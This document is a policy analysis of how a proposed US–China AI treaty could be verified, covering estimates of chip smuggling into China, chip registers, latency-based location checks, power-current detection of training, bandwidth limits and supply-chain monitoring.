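Evidence suggests that the United States has not kept good track of the chips covered by its export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's.

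Epoch reached this figure in two ways. The first method started with the chips that indictments and journalists had described as diverted or missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch then adjusted this total for false allegations, chips that never reached China and undiscovered cases. It assumed that about a quarter of diverted chips come to light, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gave a median of 530,000.

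The second method starts from the market inside China, where reselling the chips is legal. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors, and the *New York Times* found a similar number. Epoch multiplied the number of sellers by the amount each was likely to handle, then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports. The result was 700,000. Averaging simulations from the two methods produced the combined estimate.

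Other estimates are of the same order of magnitude. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk built on that figure to estimate a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. These estimates are not independent, since Epoch also took part of its market model from CNAS. Trade statistics provide some separate support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

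All of these figures depend heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected, which nobody can observe. Epoch's interval allows for a detection rate from 10% to 80%. Two of the known cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the capacity that Epoch could trace to particular diversions.

In the Supermicro case, US prosecutors accuse employees of selling $2.5 billion of servers to a company that passed most of them on to China. The indictment alleges that $510 million worth arrived in April and May 2025. A contractor pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four felonies, including obstruction of justice, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026). Supermicro's co-founder has pleaded not guilty and is due to stand trial in March 2027.

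The Megaspeed allegations began with a discrepancy. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but that Nvidia had counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 does not prove smuggling, and Epoch's low scenario assumes that none of those chips went to China. The evidence became stronger on 8 December 2026, when prosecutors unsealed an indictment accusing a Chinese electronics executive of conspiring to divert servers to China on Megaspeed's behalf, as reported in Scripps News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026).

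The other cases are smaller. A plea deal involving the company Hao Global covered 1,776 chips believed to have reached China. In October 2026, federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company accused of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

Documents and people brought these cases to light. Bloomberg's comparison of imports with installed chips is the kind of check that MIRI wants governments to make. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes several prosecutions in which encrypted messages were important evidence. The research group C4ADS (2026) found diverted chips in six months of government records and thought its count was almost certainly too low. Satellite images and power readings do not feature in these accounts,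 which fits MIRI's view that both are of little use for small clusters.

Inspections have a mixed record. A broker's $120 million order was large enough that Nvidia staff had to visit to check that the buyer had installed the equipment properly, yet Epoch still counts the order as a diversion. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that the defendants deceived inspectors about what was on site. Continuous monitoring, which MIRI proposes for declared facilities, would be considerably harder to defeat than a single visit, which shows only that chips were present that day.

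It is debatable how much this tells us about a treaty, because the export controls had little help from the country receiving the chips. Under the November agreement, China would have to search for undeclared clusters itself, and buyers who now resell chips openly would be breaking Chinese law. Many smuggled chips may also be running in ordinary Chinese data centres, where inspectors would find them easily once they had access.

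Other differences make a treaty harder to enforce. Smuggling appears to increase when legal supply shrinks. The *Financial Times* reported that more than $1 billion of chips entered China between April and July 2025, after Washington restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. A worldwide limit on training would make undeclared chips even more valuable. A government might also be the one cheating, and could use its customs service and intelligence agencies to help.

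Smuggling shows that sales records and occasional inspections do not track chips reliably when the receiving government does not cooperate. Two governments searching in earnest might still succeed. But Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have already been smuggled into China, and American negotiators would need a convincing account of where those chips were before they could trust a Chinese register.

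### Registers of chips and their owners

If someone had recorded each chip's owner from the start, much of this search would be unnecessary. Several proposals would create such a record for future chips. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a directory of chip owners as part of a system for verifying limits on training. Inspectors would choose chips at random from the directory and check what each had been used for, so the directory would need to cover nearly every high-end chip.

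Sastry and colleagues discussed an international registry of AI chips in 2024. Manufacturers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer, and each chip would carry a unique identifier. The registry could then show roughly how much computing capacity any company or country held, including chips that had been transferred several times.

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* proposes a narrower measure that one government could adopt by itself. An appendix drafts a notification requirement for AI chips as an addition to US export regulations. The Commerce Department, which administers those regulations, would keep the resulting record. This would be the quickest of the three to set up because the legal framework already exists. However, export rules do not apply to domestic sales, so the record would miss most of the chips in the United States.

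Under Article V, governments would compile a register for the treaty body that describes the hardware in each cluster but omits the owner's name and the chips' sales history. The register would help inspectors check whether anything was missing from a declared data centre, but it would not by itself reveal an undeclared one.

To detect undeclared chips, the treaty body needs an independent total to compare with the register:

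unexplained chips = chips made − chips destroyed − chips in declared facilities − chips lawfully held in small groups

The November agreement would provide most of these figures for new chips. Under Article VI, inspectors would follow chips from the factory until they are installed in a declared facility, and owners could destroy them only under supervision. Investigators would have to reconstruct the history of the tens of millions of existing chips from several years of sales records, some from resellers that have closed or have reason to lie.

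The last term in the equation is the least certain, because groups of up to sixteen chips do not have to be registered. Suppose these groups hold 1% of a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, or 200,000. If the treaty body's estimate of that figure were off by 10%, the error would be 20,000 H100-equivalents, enough to hide twenty clusters of 1,000 each.

Scher and colleagues considered requiring the registration of all chips and sales above one H100-equivalent but decided against it. They did not expect many loose chips to be unaccounted for once governments had catalogued the clusters, and they thought whistleblowers would help expose new ones. The first reason seems too optimistic given their own estimate of smuggling. Registration at sale would burden small laboratories and some individuals, but much less than moving their chips would, and it would give investigators a list of buyers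 to contact when totals did not match.

Even a complete sales register would show only who last reported buying a chip, and that buyer might have since sold it privately or moved it to another building. Electronic location checks might help locate chips that support them, but someone would still have to visit the registered address to count the rest.

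## Engineering studies of chip tracking and chip-use monitoring

Engineers have worked out how to check remotely roughly where a chip is, and chipmakers could start using the method within about a year. Finding out what a chip is doing is harder. Researchers published good results on this in 2026, but from experiments on single chips, and secure monitoring built into the chip itself still exists mostly as designs.

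### Finding a chip from its reply time

The main remote method relies on the limit to how fast a signal can travel. A trusted server at a known place, which engineers call a landmark, sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far away it can be, because light in optical fibre covers only about 200 km per millisecond. The signal travels both ways, so:

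greatest possible distance = 200 km per millisecond × reply time ÷ 2

Suppose an owner has registered a chip in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark in Singapore, about 300 km away, gets a reply in 8 milliseconds. The chip is then at most 800 km from Singapore, so it can't be in Hainan, the nearest large part of China, which is more than 1,900 km away. A cautious verifier could assume the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond. That raises the limit to 1,200 km, which still rules out Hainan.

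A slow reply is much less informative. If it takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 4,000 km, an area that includes both Kuala Lumpur and southern China. The delay could come from a congested network, an indirect cable route, or the time the chip spent computing its signature. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is near its registered address, but it can't prove that the chip has left.

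Using several landmarks narrows the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes software that finds the most likely position from a set of such distances. Fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide, according to research cited in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

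That is accurate enough for export controls, which mostly depend on the country a chip is in, but MIRI's rules depend on which building it is in. Locating a chip to within 1 km would require accounting for the delay to within 10 microseconds, which is practical only at short range. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that a landmark very close to the chip can be highly precise, so inspectors could install one at each declared facility. With a landmark in the next city, they could not determine whether 24 chips were together in one server room or spread over three.

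Verifying the location of chips looks cheap. IAPS's 2024 report *Location Verification for AI Chips* found that software alone could probably do this on existing chips, less precisely than GPS but in a way that is harder to falsify. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) repeats the IAPS report's estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. If one network of landmarks could serve all of the world's roughly 20 million AI chips, even the highest running cost would be less than a dollar per chip per year.

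Engineers have already run a rudimentary version of location reporting on Nvidia H100s. In July 2025, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis gave location reporting their lowest grade, for measures with no working prototype, but that grade is now out of date. MIRI's survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated that this kind of tracking would take two to four years. Avellar and Grunewald list it among methods that could be in use in about a year.

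### CSET's assessment

*Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is more cautious. It concludes that the United States could deploy location checks at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". The checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. But they have significant shortcomings, which the researchers believe have received too little attention.

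Feldgoise explained the reasoning in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October interview with Tavenner. The team judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only reply-time checks and physical inspections met all four criteria. The others, including GPS, fell short on security, and some were also weak on accuracy or verifiability.

Avellar and Grunewald rated several of the same methods and were kinder to one of them:

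| Method | Effectiveness, according to Avellar and Grunewald | CSET's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Reply-time checks | High | Passes all four criteria |
| On-site inspections | High | Passes all four criteria |
| Owners send in chips on request | High | Not secure enough |
| Video inspections | Medium | Not secure enough |

In the disputed method, officials pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby embassy or similar office. The deadline is too short for the owner to bring a chip back from abroad. If an owner had secretly resold a tenth of its chips, a request for 20 would have a good chance of including at least one of them:

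1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

If only 1% of the chips were missing, the chance would fall to 18%. The burden on owners would be modest. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, which already replaced about 0.45% of them each year because of faults.

CSET's doubts about security seem reasonable, because the result depends on how well the official can tell the right chip from a substitute. Checking a chip's cryptographic identity while it is switched on, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest for inspections, would be a stronger test than reading its label. With that addition, the method could help confirm registers in countries where the treaty body has few staff.

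CSET also compared the costs of its two preferred methods, inspections and reply-time checks. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than reply-time checks did. Because this held in every scenario, it probably doesn't depend on any single assumption, though it still depends on the model. CSET recommends combining the two methods, using a small number of inspections to follow up suspicious results.

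The simulations address a narrower problem than MIRI's. Reply-time checks work only once a chip is installed and connected to a network, so they don't cover shipping or storage. A government hiding a cluster would keep it offline. Inspectors would then notice only that some registered chips had stopped replying, and would get no warning about unregistered ones. The checks would do little to find the hundreds of thousands of chips already smuggled into China unless their owners connected them voluntarily.

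Owners can also interfere with the timing, and someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* addresses key extraction by identifying a GPU from the peculiarities of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

CSET wants a certified third party to operate the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest, and a single body to track where each chip belongs, even after several resales. A treaty would make this harder because neither the United States nor China would want to rely on the other's servers. Each could run its own landmark servers, since the distance limit holds for any server whose clock and location the verifier trusts. But each country would still have to trust the chips' keys, and Huawei would presumably issue the keys for its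 own chips.

### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia is developing a version of this technology, which Avellar and Grunewald describe as part of optional software that helps data-centre owners manage their chips. The technology estimates a chip's location from communication delays with servers that Nvidia runs, and will reportedly appear first on the Blackwell generation. In November 2026 the American congressman Bill Foster said Nvidia had told him privately that it could locate its AI chips, according to Vlachakis's article *NVIDIA* (2026) on the Greek site Techblog.

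Nvidia's work is good evidence that the method is practical for the largest chip designer. It is weaker evidence about enforcement, because the software is optional and an owner with something to hide can choose not to install it. That could change for exported chips if Congress passes the Chip Security Act, which was part of the November negotiations over the annual defence bill (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

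### Records and licences inside the chip

A chip's location does not reveal whether it is training a banned model. The earliest detailed proposal for checking this was Shavit's in 2023, which is also the source of the directory of chip owners discussed earlier. Under this scheme, firmware on each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model parameters in the chip's memory. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to reproduce any part of it. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips, ask the developer which run had produced them, and repeat short stretches of that run to check the answer.

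The sample could be small, because a large run uses many chips for a long time. If 1,000 of a company's 100,000 chips had taken part in an undeclared run, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. Shavit published a design, not a working system, and it depends on firmware that an owner can't alter, even with physical access to the chip and plenty of time.

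In January 2024 Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers developed the idea of built-in controls further in a report for CNAS. Among other measures, they proposed a digital operating licence that owners would have to renew regularly. If a chip went missing, the regulator could refuse to renew its licence, and the chip would stop working properly without anyone having to find it. Commercial chips already contained much of the technology needed, but it would have to be made much more secure to withstand a hostile government with physical access to the hardware. MIRI's estimate that secure mechanisms would take two to five years to develop comes from this report.

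*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a July 2025 working paper from the research organisation RAND, found that security features in a chip could give inspectors the clearest view of how it is used. But it also found unsolved technical problems and "severe security challenges", and warned that governments might have to replace insecure chips. It treats untrusted suppliers as one of the main risks. In a treaty between rivals, each side would rely on security features that the other side's companies might have designed.

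*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, MIRI's survey, similarly concludes that new chips may be necessary. A secure system would need to prevent someone from reinstalling older firmware. H100s appear to have this protection, but the survey says it is probably too weak.

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which James Petrie, Onni Aarne and others have been developing since 2024. It would put a secure processor beside the AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor would monitor the chip's work and enforce rules, such as a limit on training. Governments could later agree to change the rules without replacing the hardware.

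*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes that such a device could also measure its own distance from a landmark and report only that it was in a permitted area. This would suit a government that did not want to reveal the exact location of a military site. If the enclosure were strong enough, inspectors would hardly need to know where a chip was, because the device would enforce its rules anywhere. The treaty could then drop most of its requirements to move chips. But this part of the field is the furthest from use, and it would do nothing about the tens of millions of chips people already own.

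### Limiting the links between chips

Inspectors could also restrict how chips communicate, without looking at what they compute. In 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed chips that could connect at high speed only within a fixed group. The proposal relies on the fact that chips exchange far more data in training than a finished model sends to its users.

Suppose several groups of chips are training copies of one model with 100 billion parameters. After each step, the groups have to combine their changes to all the parameters. At two bytes per parameter, that is 200 gigabytes. MIRI's definition of a cluster uses a threshold of 25 gigabits per second, and over a link of that speed each exchange would take:

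200 gigabytes × 8 bits ÷ 25 gigabits per second = 64 seconds

The chips would spend much of their time waiting. By contrast, a group producing 10,000 tokens a second for users, at about four bytes each, would need only 0.32 megabits per second. That is less than a ten-thousandth of the link's capacity, so customers would not notice a slowdown.

Inspectors could apply such a limit to existing chips by fitting slower switches or removing cables, and a camera could confirm that nobody reversed the change. MIRI's plan suggests that companies install bandwidth limits before an agreement begins. But the limit would not prevent training inside one group, and the fastest groups are growing, with a single Nvidia rack now connecting 72 chips. Training methods that exchange data less often would also weaken the limit. RAND's fixed group was only a design, and the calculation above leaves out many details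 of real networks, so negotiators would need experiments before choosing a number.

### Telling training from inference by electric current

The most useful new experiments measure a chip's electricity use. Each step of training ends with an update to the model's parameters, which doesn't happen in inference. This update depends mainly on memory speed, so it draws current in a distinctive pattern.

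Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari showed in 2026 that readings from a GPU's sensors could distinguish the two with about 98% accuracy on nine types of GPU. But these readings pass through software the owner controls, so a dishonest owner could falsify them.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 open language models with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. They then trained a classifier to recognise training, inference and other computing. It was right 97% of the time when tested on models that were not in its training data.

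They also made 680 recordings in which they disguised training as inference in four ways. They tested the classifier on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises and 48% to 88% under the fourth. Adding a rule that checks directly for the parameter update raised the result for the fourth to at least 98%.

The disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%. On MIRI's assumptions, 1,000 H100s take 12 days to perform 10^24 operations. The same slowdowns would extend that to between 16 and 38 days, giving inspectors more time to notice.

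*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) takes a different approach that needs no examples of cheating. The owner declares what a chip will be doing, and the inspector records the chip's supply current during that permitted work. Software then flags any current that doesn't resemble the recording. In principle, this is harder to evade because hidden training would have to resemble the declared work, not just look unlike training.

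Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by one H200. Monitoring software checked the recordings in five-second windows and flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including five kinds of disguised training. In a continuous test, Kimpson hid short episodes of training within work declared as inference. The software detected all 188 episodes that counted, usually within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

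| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | The GPU's own sensors | Current, from an outside probe | Current, from an outside probe |
| Hardware | Nine types of GPU | One H200 | One H200 |
| Recordings of | Training and inference | 17 language models, 25 other tasks | One small language model, some other tasks |
| Main result | 98% accuracy | 97% accuracy | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged |
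| Hardest disguise | 43% detected | 48–88%, or at least 98% with the extra rule | At least 99.9% detected |

The results in the last row are not directly comparable, because the three studies used different disguises. Kimpson's model also had only 168 million parameters, far fewer than any model in Gargiulo and Kulp's study. Kimpson did not test the monitor against an owner who studied it and adjusted the disguise in response, as a determined government would.

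Kimpson also acknowledged that the method depends on the quality of the original recording. If the inspector leaves out some permitted activity, the monitor raises alarms almost constantly, so the fault is obvious. A corrupt recording is harder to notice, because the monitor can miss hidden training and raise no alarms. Testing the monitor on known training reveals some of these faults but not all. Inspectors would therefore need close control of the chips while they made the recording.

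False alarms would be a serious problem at full scale. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an hour. That rate is uncertain because it rests on a single alarm, but even a rate a hundred times lower would mean more than 100 an hour. Inspectors could reduce the number by ignoring brief alarms and looking for chips that set them off repeatedly. On MIRI's figures, finishing a 10^24-operation run within a year would require keeping at least 32 H100s busy throughout, so a real violation should be persistent. No published experiment has tested this approach with many chips at once.

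Measuring a whole building's power use would require far fewer probes. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) examines whether an outside meter could detect a large training run among the other work in a data centre. The researchers had no real power readings, so they used readings from a mathematical model. The study can help engineers design a trial, but it can't show how well the method would work at an actual site.

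Inspectors would also have to add up how much training each group of chips had done, not just distinguish training from inference. MIRI's treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP but allow smaller ones, with approval required for those above 10^22. Neither current-probe study recorded reinforcement learning, now an important part of post-training, which alternates between generating text and updating the model.

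### Recording traffic and repeating declared work

Network records could help inspectors check an owner's account of what its chips did. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would sit on every connection between a data centre and the outside world. It would keep a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if the data changes but does not reveal the data. Inspectors would get a record that the owner could not rewrite later, and users' conversations would stay private.

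This device is meant to make it harder to get the results of hidden training out of the building, but it would not directly stop the training. Further devices on the internal network could record the data that chips exchange during a computation, at greater cost.

Inspectors could use such records to repeat some of the declared work, as Shavit proposed for training. They would choose a hash at random, ask the owner for the data behind it, run the same computation on a computer that both sides trusted, and compare the results. Repeating one task in a thousand would add only about 0.1% to the total computing, and an owner who had lied about many tasks would soon fail a check.

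The trusted computer is the hard part because the owner would have to load its model onto the machine, and a leading model's parameters are among a company's most valuable secrets. Small rounding differences between computers may also keep results from matching exactly even when the owner is honest, so inspectors would have to decide how much difference to accept.

Repeating declared work also doesn't reveal work that the owner left out. If a company accounts for 60% of its chips' capacity, inspectors still need to confirm that the other 40% was idle. Current probes are well suited to this because an idle chip is easy to recognise. The two methods would be much stronger together than either alone, but this literature doesn't yet include a full trial of the combination.

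### Does the new work change MIRI's conclusion?

Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have physical access to chips until tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips are ready, which MIRI expects to take two to five years.

The estimate is nearly three years old, but the mechanisms may still be far from ready, because it covers development time from the start of a serious effort and the flexHEG papers are still proposing what to build. The security problems that RAND identified in 2025 also make the lower end of the range look optimistic for hardware that has to resist a hostile state. MIRI was therefore right not to rely on these mechanisms at the start.

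Location checks have progressed faster than MIRI expected, and they would make the register of chips easier to maintain. But they do not remove the need for inspectors, because one can infer little about how a chip is used from its location.

The current-probe experiments matter more because they suggest that inspectors could detect training without reading a company's code or relying on its software, which would make monitoring more acceptable to owners. But Gargiulo and Kulp say their method needs physical access to the hardware and probably continuous on-site monitoring. This favors putting chips where inspectors already work, so the best new evidence supports consolidation for large and medium-sized sites.

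The case for moving small clusters is less clear. If engineers could seal an electrical current probe onto a server and make it report tampering, a university might keep its 24 chips in the basement and accept occasional visits. Registering chips without moving them looks weak because they go unmonitored between inspections, and the probe would fill much of that gap. Nobody has shown that a sealed probe could resist tampering by a determined owner, but a trial would cost little compared with moving thousands of small clusters, and governments should run one before they insist on the move.

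MIRI's proposal faces a larger difficulty at big data centres in the first months. Most of these methods require physical access, but inspectors would also need equipment that works on tens of thousands of chips. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a non-expert, concludes that the tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down until the tools were ready. MIRI says these sites could keep serving customers while inspectors moved in. With the technology of late 2026, that would probably require crude measures such as cutting the fast links between racks, and it would leave inspectors less certain about what the chips were doing than the treaty assumes.

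## What the regime would require of chip designers, foundries and equipment makers

New AI chips are much easier to control than those already in use, because only a few companies can make them. Article VI of MIRI's drafts would put those companies under monitoring from the factory to the customer's data centre. The industry could probably adapt to most of this, because it extends duties that some chipmakers already have. Article VIII would restrict work on better chips, which the industry would find far harder to accept because chip companies make their money by selling a faster chip every year or two.

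### From the lithography machine to the server

Nvidia designs chips but has no factories. To make one of its AI chips, TSMC prints the processor's circuits onto silicon wafers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines from ASML. A memory company supplies high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. A packaging plant joins the two, testers weed out faulty units, and a server maker builds the rest into racks. Under the November agreement, the companies at each step would face these requirements:

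| Step | Main companies | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing equipment | ASML, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron | US and Chinese approval of every sale |
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Huawei | Limits on better designs (Article VIII) |
| Processor fabrication | TSMC, Samsung, SMIC | Monitoring in the factory |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Monitoring in the factory |
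| Packaging and testing | TSMC, ASE, Amkor | Monitoring in the plant |
| Server assembly | Dell, HPE, Supermicro, Lenovo | Monitoring in the plant |
| Sale and delivery | All of the above | Approval, 14 days' notice, and tracking until installation |

Scher and colleagues describe how concentrated the chip supply chain was in 2025. TSMC had around 90% of the market for the most advanced processors in AI chips, and probably only two or three plants ran the process used for most of them. ASML was the only maker of EUV machines. Nvidia designed the vast majority of AI chips, although Google has since become a large supplier. TSMC makes both companies' chips, so it makes sense to start monitoring at the factories rather than with the designers.

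MIRI's precedent is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which allowed thirteen years of inspections at former missile plants. Inspectors could watch the gates and weigh any departing vehicle big enough to carry a missile, and sometimes x-ray it. Chips fit in a briefcase and look much like other electronics, so inspectors would have to be inside the plant, not just at its gates. Scher and colleagues expect them to recognise current AI chips by their large HBM capacity and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. Gaming cards use a different kind of memory, so inspectors using this test would miss them, even though the drafts count all GPUs as AI chips.

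Inspectors would also need the factory's test results. Many chips on a wafer fail, and a dishonest manager could record working chips as failures and take them out with the scrap. A standard wafer holds about 60 chips the size of an H100. Suppose a factory secretly made chips a quarter as fast as an H100 and only a third of them worked:

60 × 1/3 = 20 working chips per wafer

200 wafers × 20 = 4,000 chips, equal to 1,000 H100s

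A factory that processes 20,000 wafers a month could make enough chips for a banned training run by diverting less than 0.1% of its yearly output. Inspectors could catch this by comparing the number of processors with the amount of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), since the secret chips would need memory too. The drafts leave the monitoring methods to an unwritten annex, which would have to include this kind of accounting.

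### Approvals, notice and the power to stop production

Companies would need the treaty body's authorisation to sell AI chips, which it would normally give for sales within and between member countries. Approval would not be the default for manufacturing equipment. The version of the treaty on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website bases approval on the risk that the buyer will divert the equipment or leave the treaty. The November agreement also requires the council to agree unanimously, so either the United States or China could stop ASML from selling a machine to a factory in Japan. Scher and colleagues are stricter about equipment because AI chips last only a few years, while a factory can keep producing them for many more. They worry that a country might join, build up its chip industry and then withdraw.

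A member that withdrew would lose its factories as well as its chips. During the 12 months' notice, it would have to move its advanced chipmaking equipment to approved control abroad or make it permanently inoperable. The drafts define advanced chips as those made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which includes many ordinary phone and car chips. To leave, South Korea or China would therefore have to dismantle much of an industry that has little to do with AI. This would strongly discourage members from leaving, but it also gives countries a strong reason not to join.

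Article V's 14-day notice for moving chips could apply several times to the same chip. A bare processor is already an integrated circuit designed for AI, so a company might need approval to send it to the packaging plant, then to the server maker and then to the customer. Companies could avoid most of the delay by filing the notices early. Failing to do so would be costly, since two weeks of sales of Nvidia's B300 chip were worth about $3.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025, based on Epoch AI's figures.

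Article VI also conflicts with the exemption for small owners. It requires monitoring of all new AI chips until someone installs them in a declared facility, yet Article V lets people keep up to about sixteen H100-equivalents elsewhere. Read literally, Article VI would prevent a university lab from buying even one new chip for its own server room. MIRI probably did not intend this, because under Article V governments would watch for small buyers assembling clusters. Negotiators would need to add a provision allowing small sales.

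Paragraph 2 requires AI chip production to stop wherever monitoring is not feasible or not yet in place, until the treaty body declares the arrangements acceptable. Owners of existing clusters get 120 days to comply with Article V, but there is no grace period for factories. A wafer spends about three months in production, so a sudden stop could leave many wafers unfinished, and governments would need to have inspectors in place before the agreement took effect. Under the November agreement, the United States and China can each veto the treaty body's decisions, so either could apparently keep the other's factories closed by refusing to accept the monitoring there.

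### A limit on yearly output

Scher and colleagues suggest no figure for the council's limit on annual chip production, but the effect could be large. If the world's stock reaches 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, as Epoch AI's growth rate implies, companies will have added about 30 million during the year. At the same rate they would add another 75 million in 2027. Suppose instead that the council allowed them to replace a fifth of the stock each year and expand it by a tenth:

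50 million × (0.2 + 0.1) = 15 million H100-equivalents

Output would then be half that of 2026 and a fifth of what the industry would otherwise make in 2027. The council would also have to choose whether to limit the number of chips or their total computing capacity. One B300 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so a limit on the number of chips would let total capacity grow as owners replaced old ones. A limit on capacity would prevent that but cut the number of chips sold even further.

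Companies that had built factories for a growing market would have idle equipment. Taiwan and South Korea would bear much of this cost, but the council that set the limit would at first include only the United States and China.

### Restrictions on better chips

Article VIII restricts research into the "design of more performant or more efficient AI chips" and into better ways of making chips or components relevant to AI. The treaty body would classify this research as either controlled or prohibited. Companies could continue controlled research under monitoring, but governments would have to stop prohibited research, and nobody could fund, teach or publish it. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues describe the rule on chip design as a ban, although the article would let the treaty body allow the work under monitoring.

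MIRI's main concern is that more efficient chips are easier to hide. If new chips did the same work on a tenth of the power, a data centre with the capacity of 10,000 H100s would need only 1.4 megawatts. A data centre with 1,000 H100s needs that much today, and satellites do not reliably find centres of that size. MIRI also fears that new manufacturing methods would allow chip production outside the few known factories.

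The restriction would end the industry's present product cycle. Data-centre owners replace working chips because newer ones do more for the same money and electricity. If Nvidia and AMD could not offer an improvement, customers would keep their chips until they wore out. Designers could still work on chips that were easier to monitor, which MIRI wants, as long as they were no faster or more efficient. But this would be a much smaller business.

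The agreement could also slow improvements in phones and laptops. Scher and colleagues expect monitoring of chip production to have little effect on other products, since inspectors can tell AI chips from phone chips. Research is much harder to separate, because an improvement in TSMC's manufacturing process helps with both kinds of chip. Under a strict reading of the fabrication clause, phone makers might have to keep using manufacturing processes from the year the agreement took effect. The treaty body could avoid much of this harm by classing the research as controlled and forbidding AI chipmakers to use the results. But factories would then have better technology, which a government could quickly use for AI chips if it left the agreement.

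The case for monitoring production is much stronger than the case for this freeze. If inspectors can follow every new chip to a declared data centre, a chip's efficiency matters mainly if someone steals it or makes it secretly. Governments could begin with monitoring under Article VI and restrict new designs only if tracking proved unreliable. But they might discover that tracking had failed only after more efficient chips had gone missing.

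### Taiwan and China

Most AI chips come from Taiwan, which could not easily sign the agreement because China claims the island and most governments do not recognise it as a state. MIRI suggests copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear energy. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

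The nuclear precedent is useful, but the chip agreement would be harder to extend to Taiwan. The nuclear inspectors work for an international agency, whereas the November agreement relies heavily on American and Chinese officials to check compliance. Taiwan would be very reluctant to let Chinese officials into the factories on which its economy depends. The online draft would be easier for Taiwan to accept because an international body does the monitoring. Negotiators would also have to give Taiwan a legal status close to membership, because Article VI sets a presumption against selling chips or equipment to anyone outside a member state. Without an exception, TSMC could not buy equipment from ASML.

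China is building its own version of the whole chip supply chain, which poses a different problem. Export controls keep EUV machines out of the country, so SMIC, its largest foundry, uses older lithography machines to make processors for Huawei. The MIRI Technical Governance Team describes Chinese progress as slow in an essay, and according to the If Anyone Builds It site, copying the supply chain would probably take even an advanced country more than a decade. These judgements may be right about matching TSMC, but they are little guide to how many weaker chips China can make, and Huawei has already overtaken Nvidia in China.

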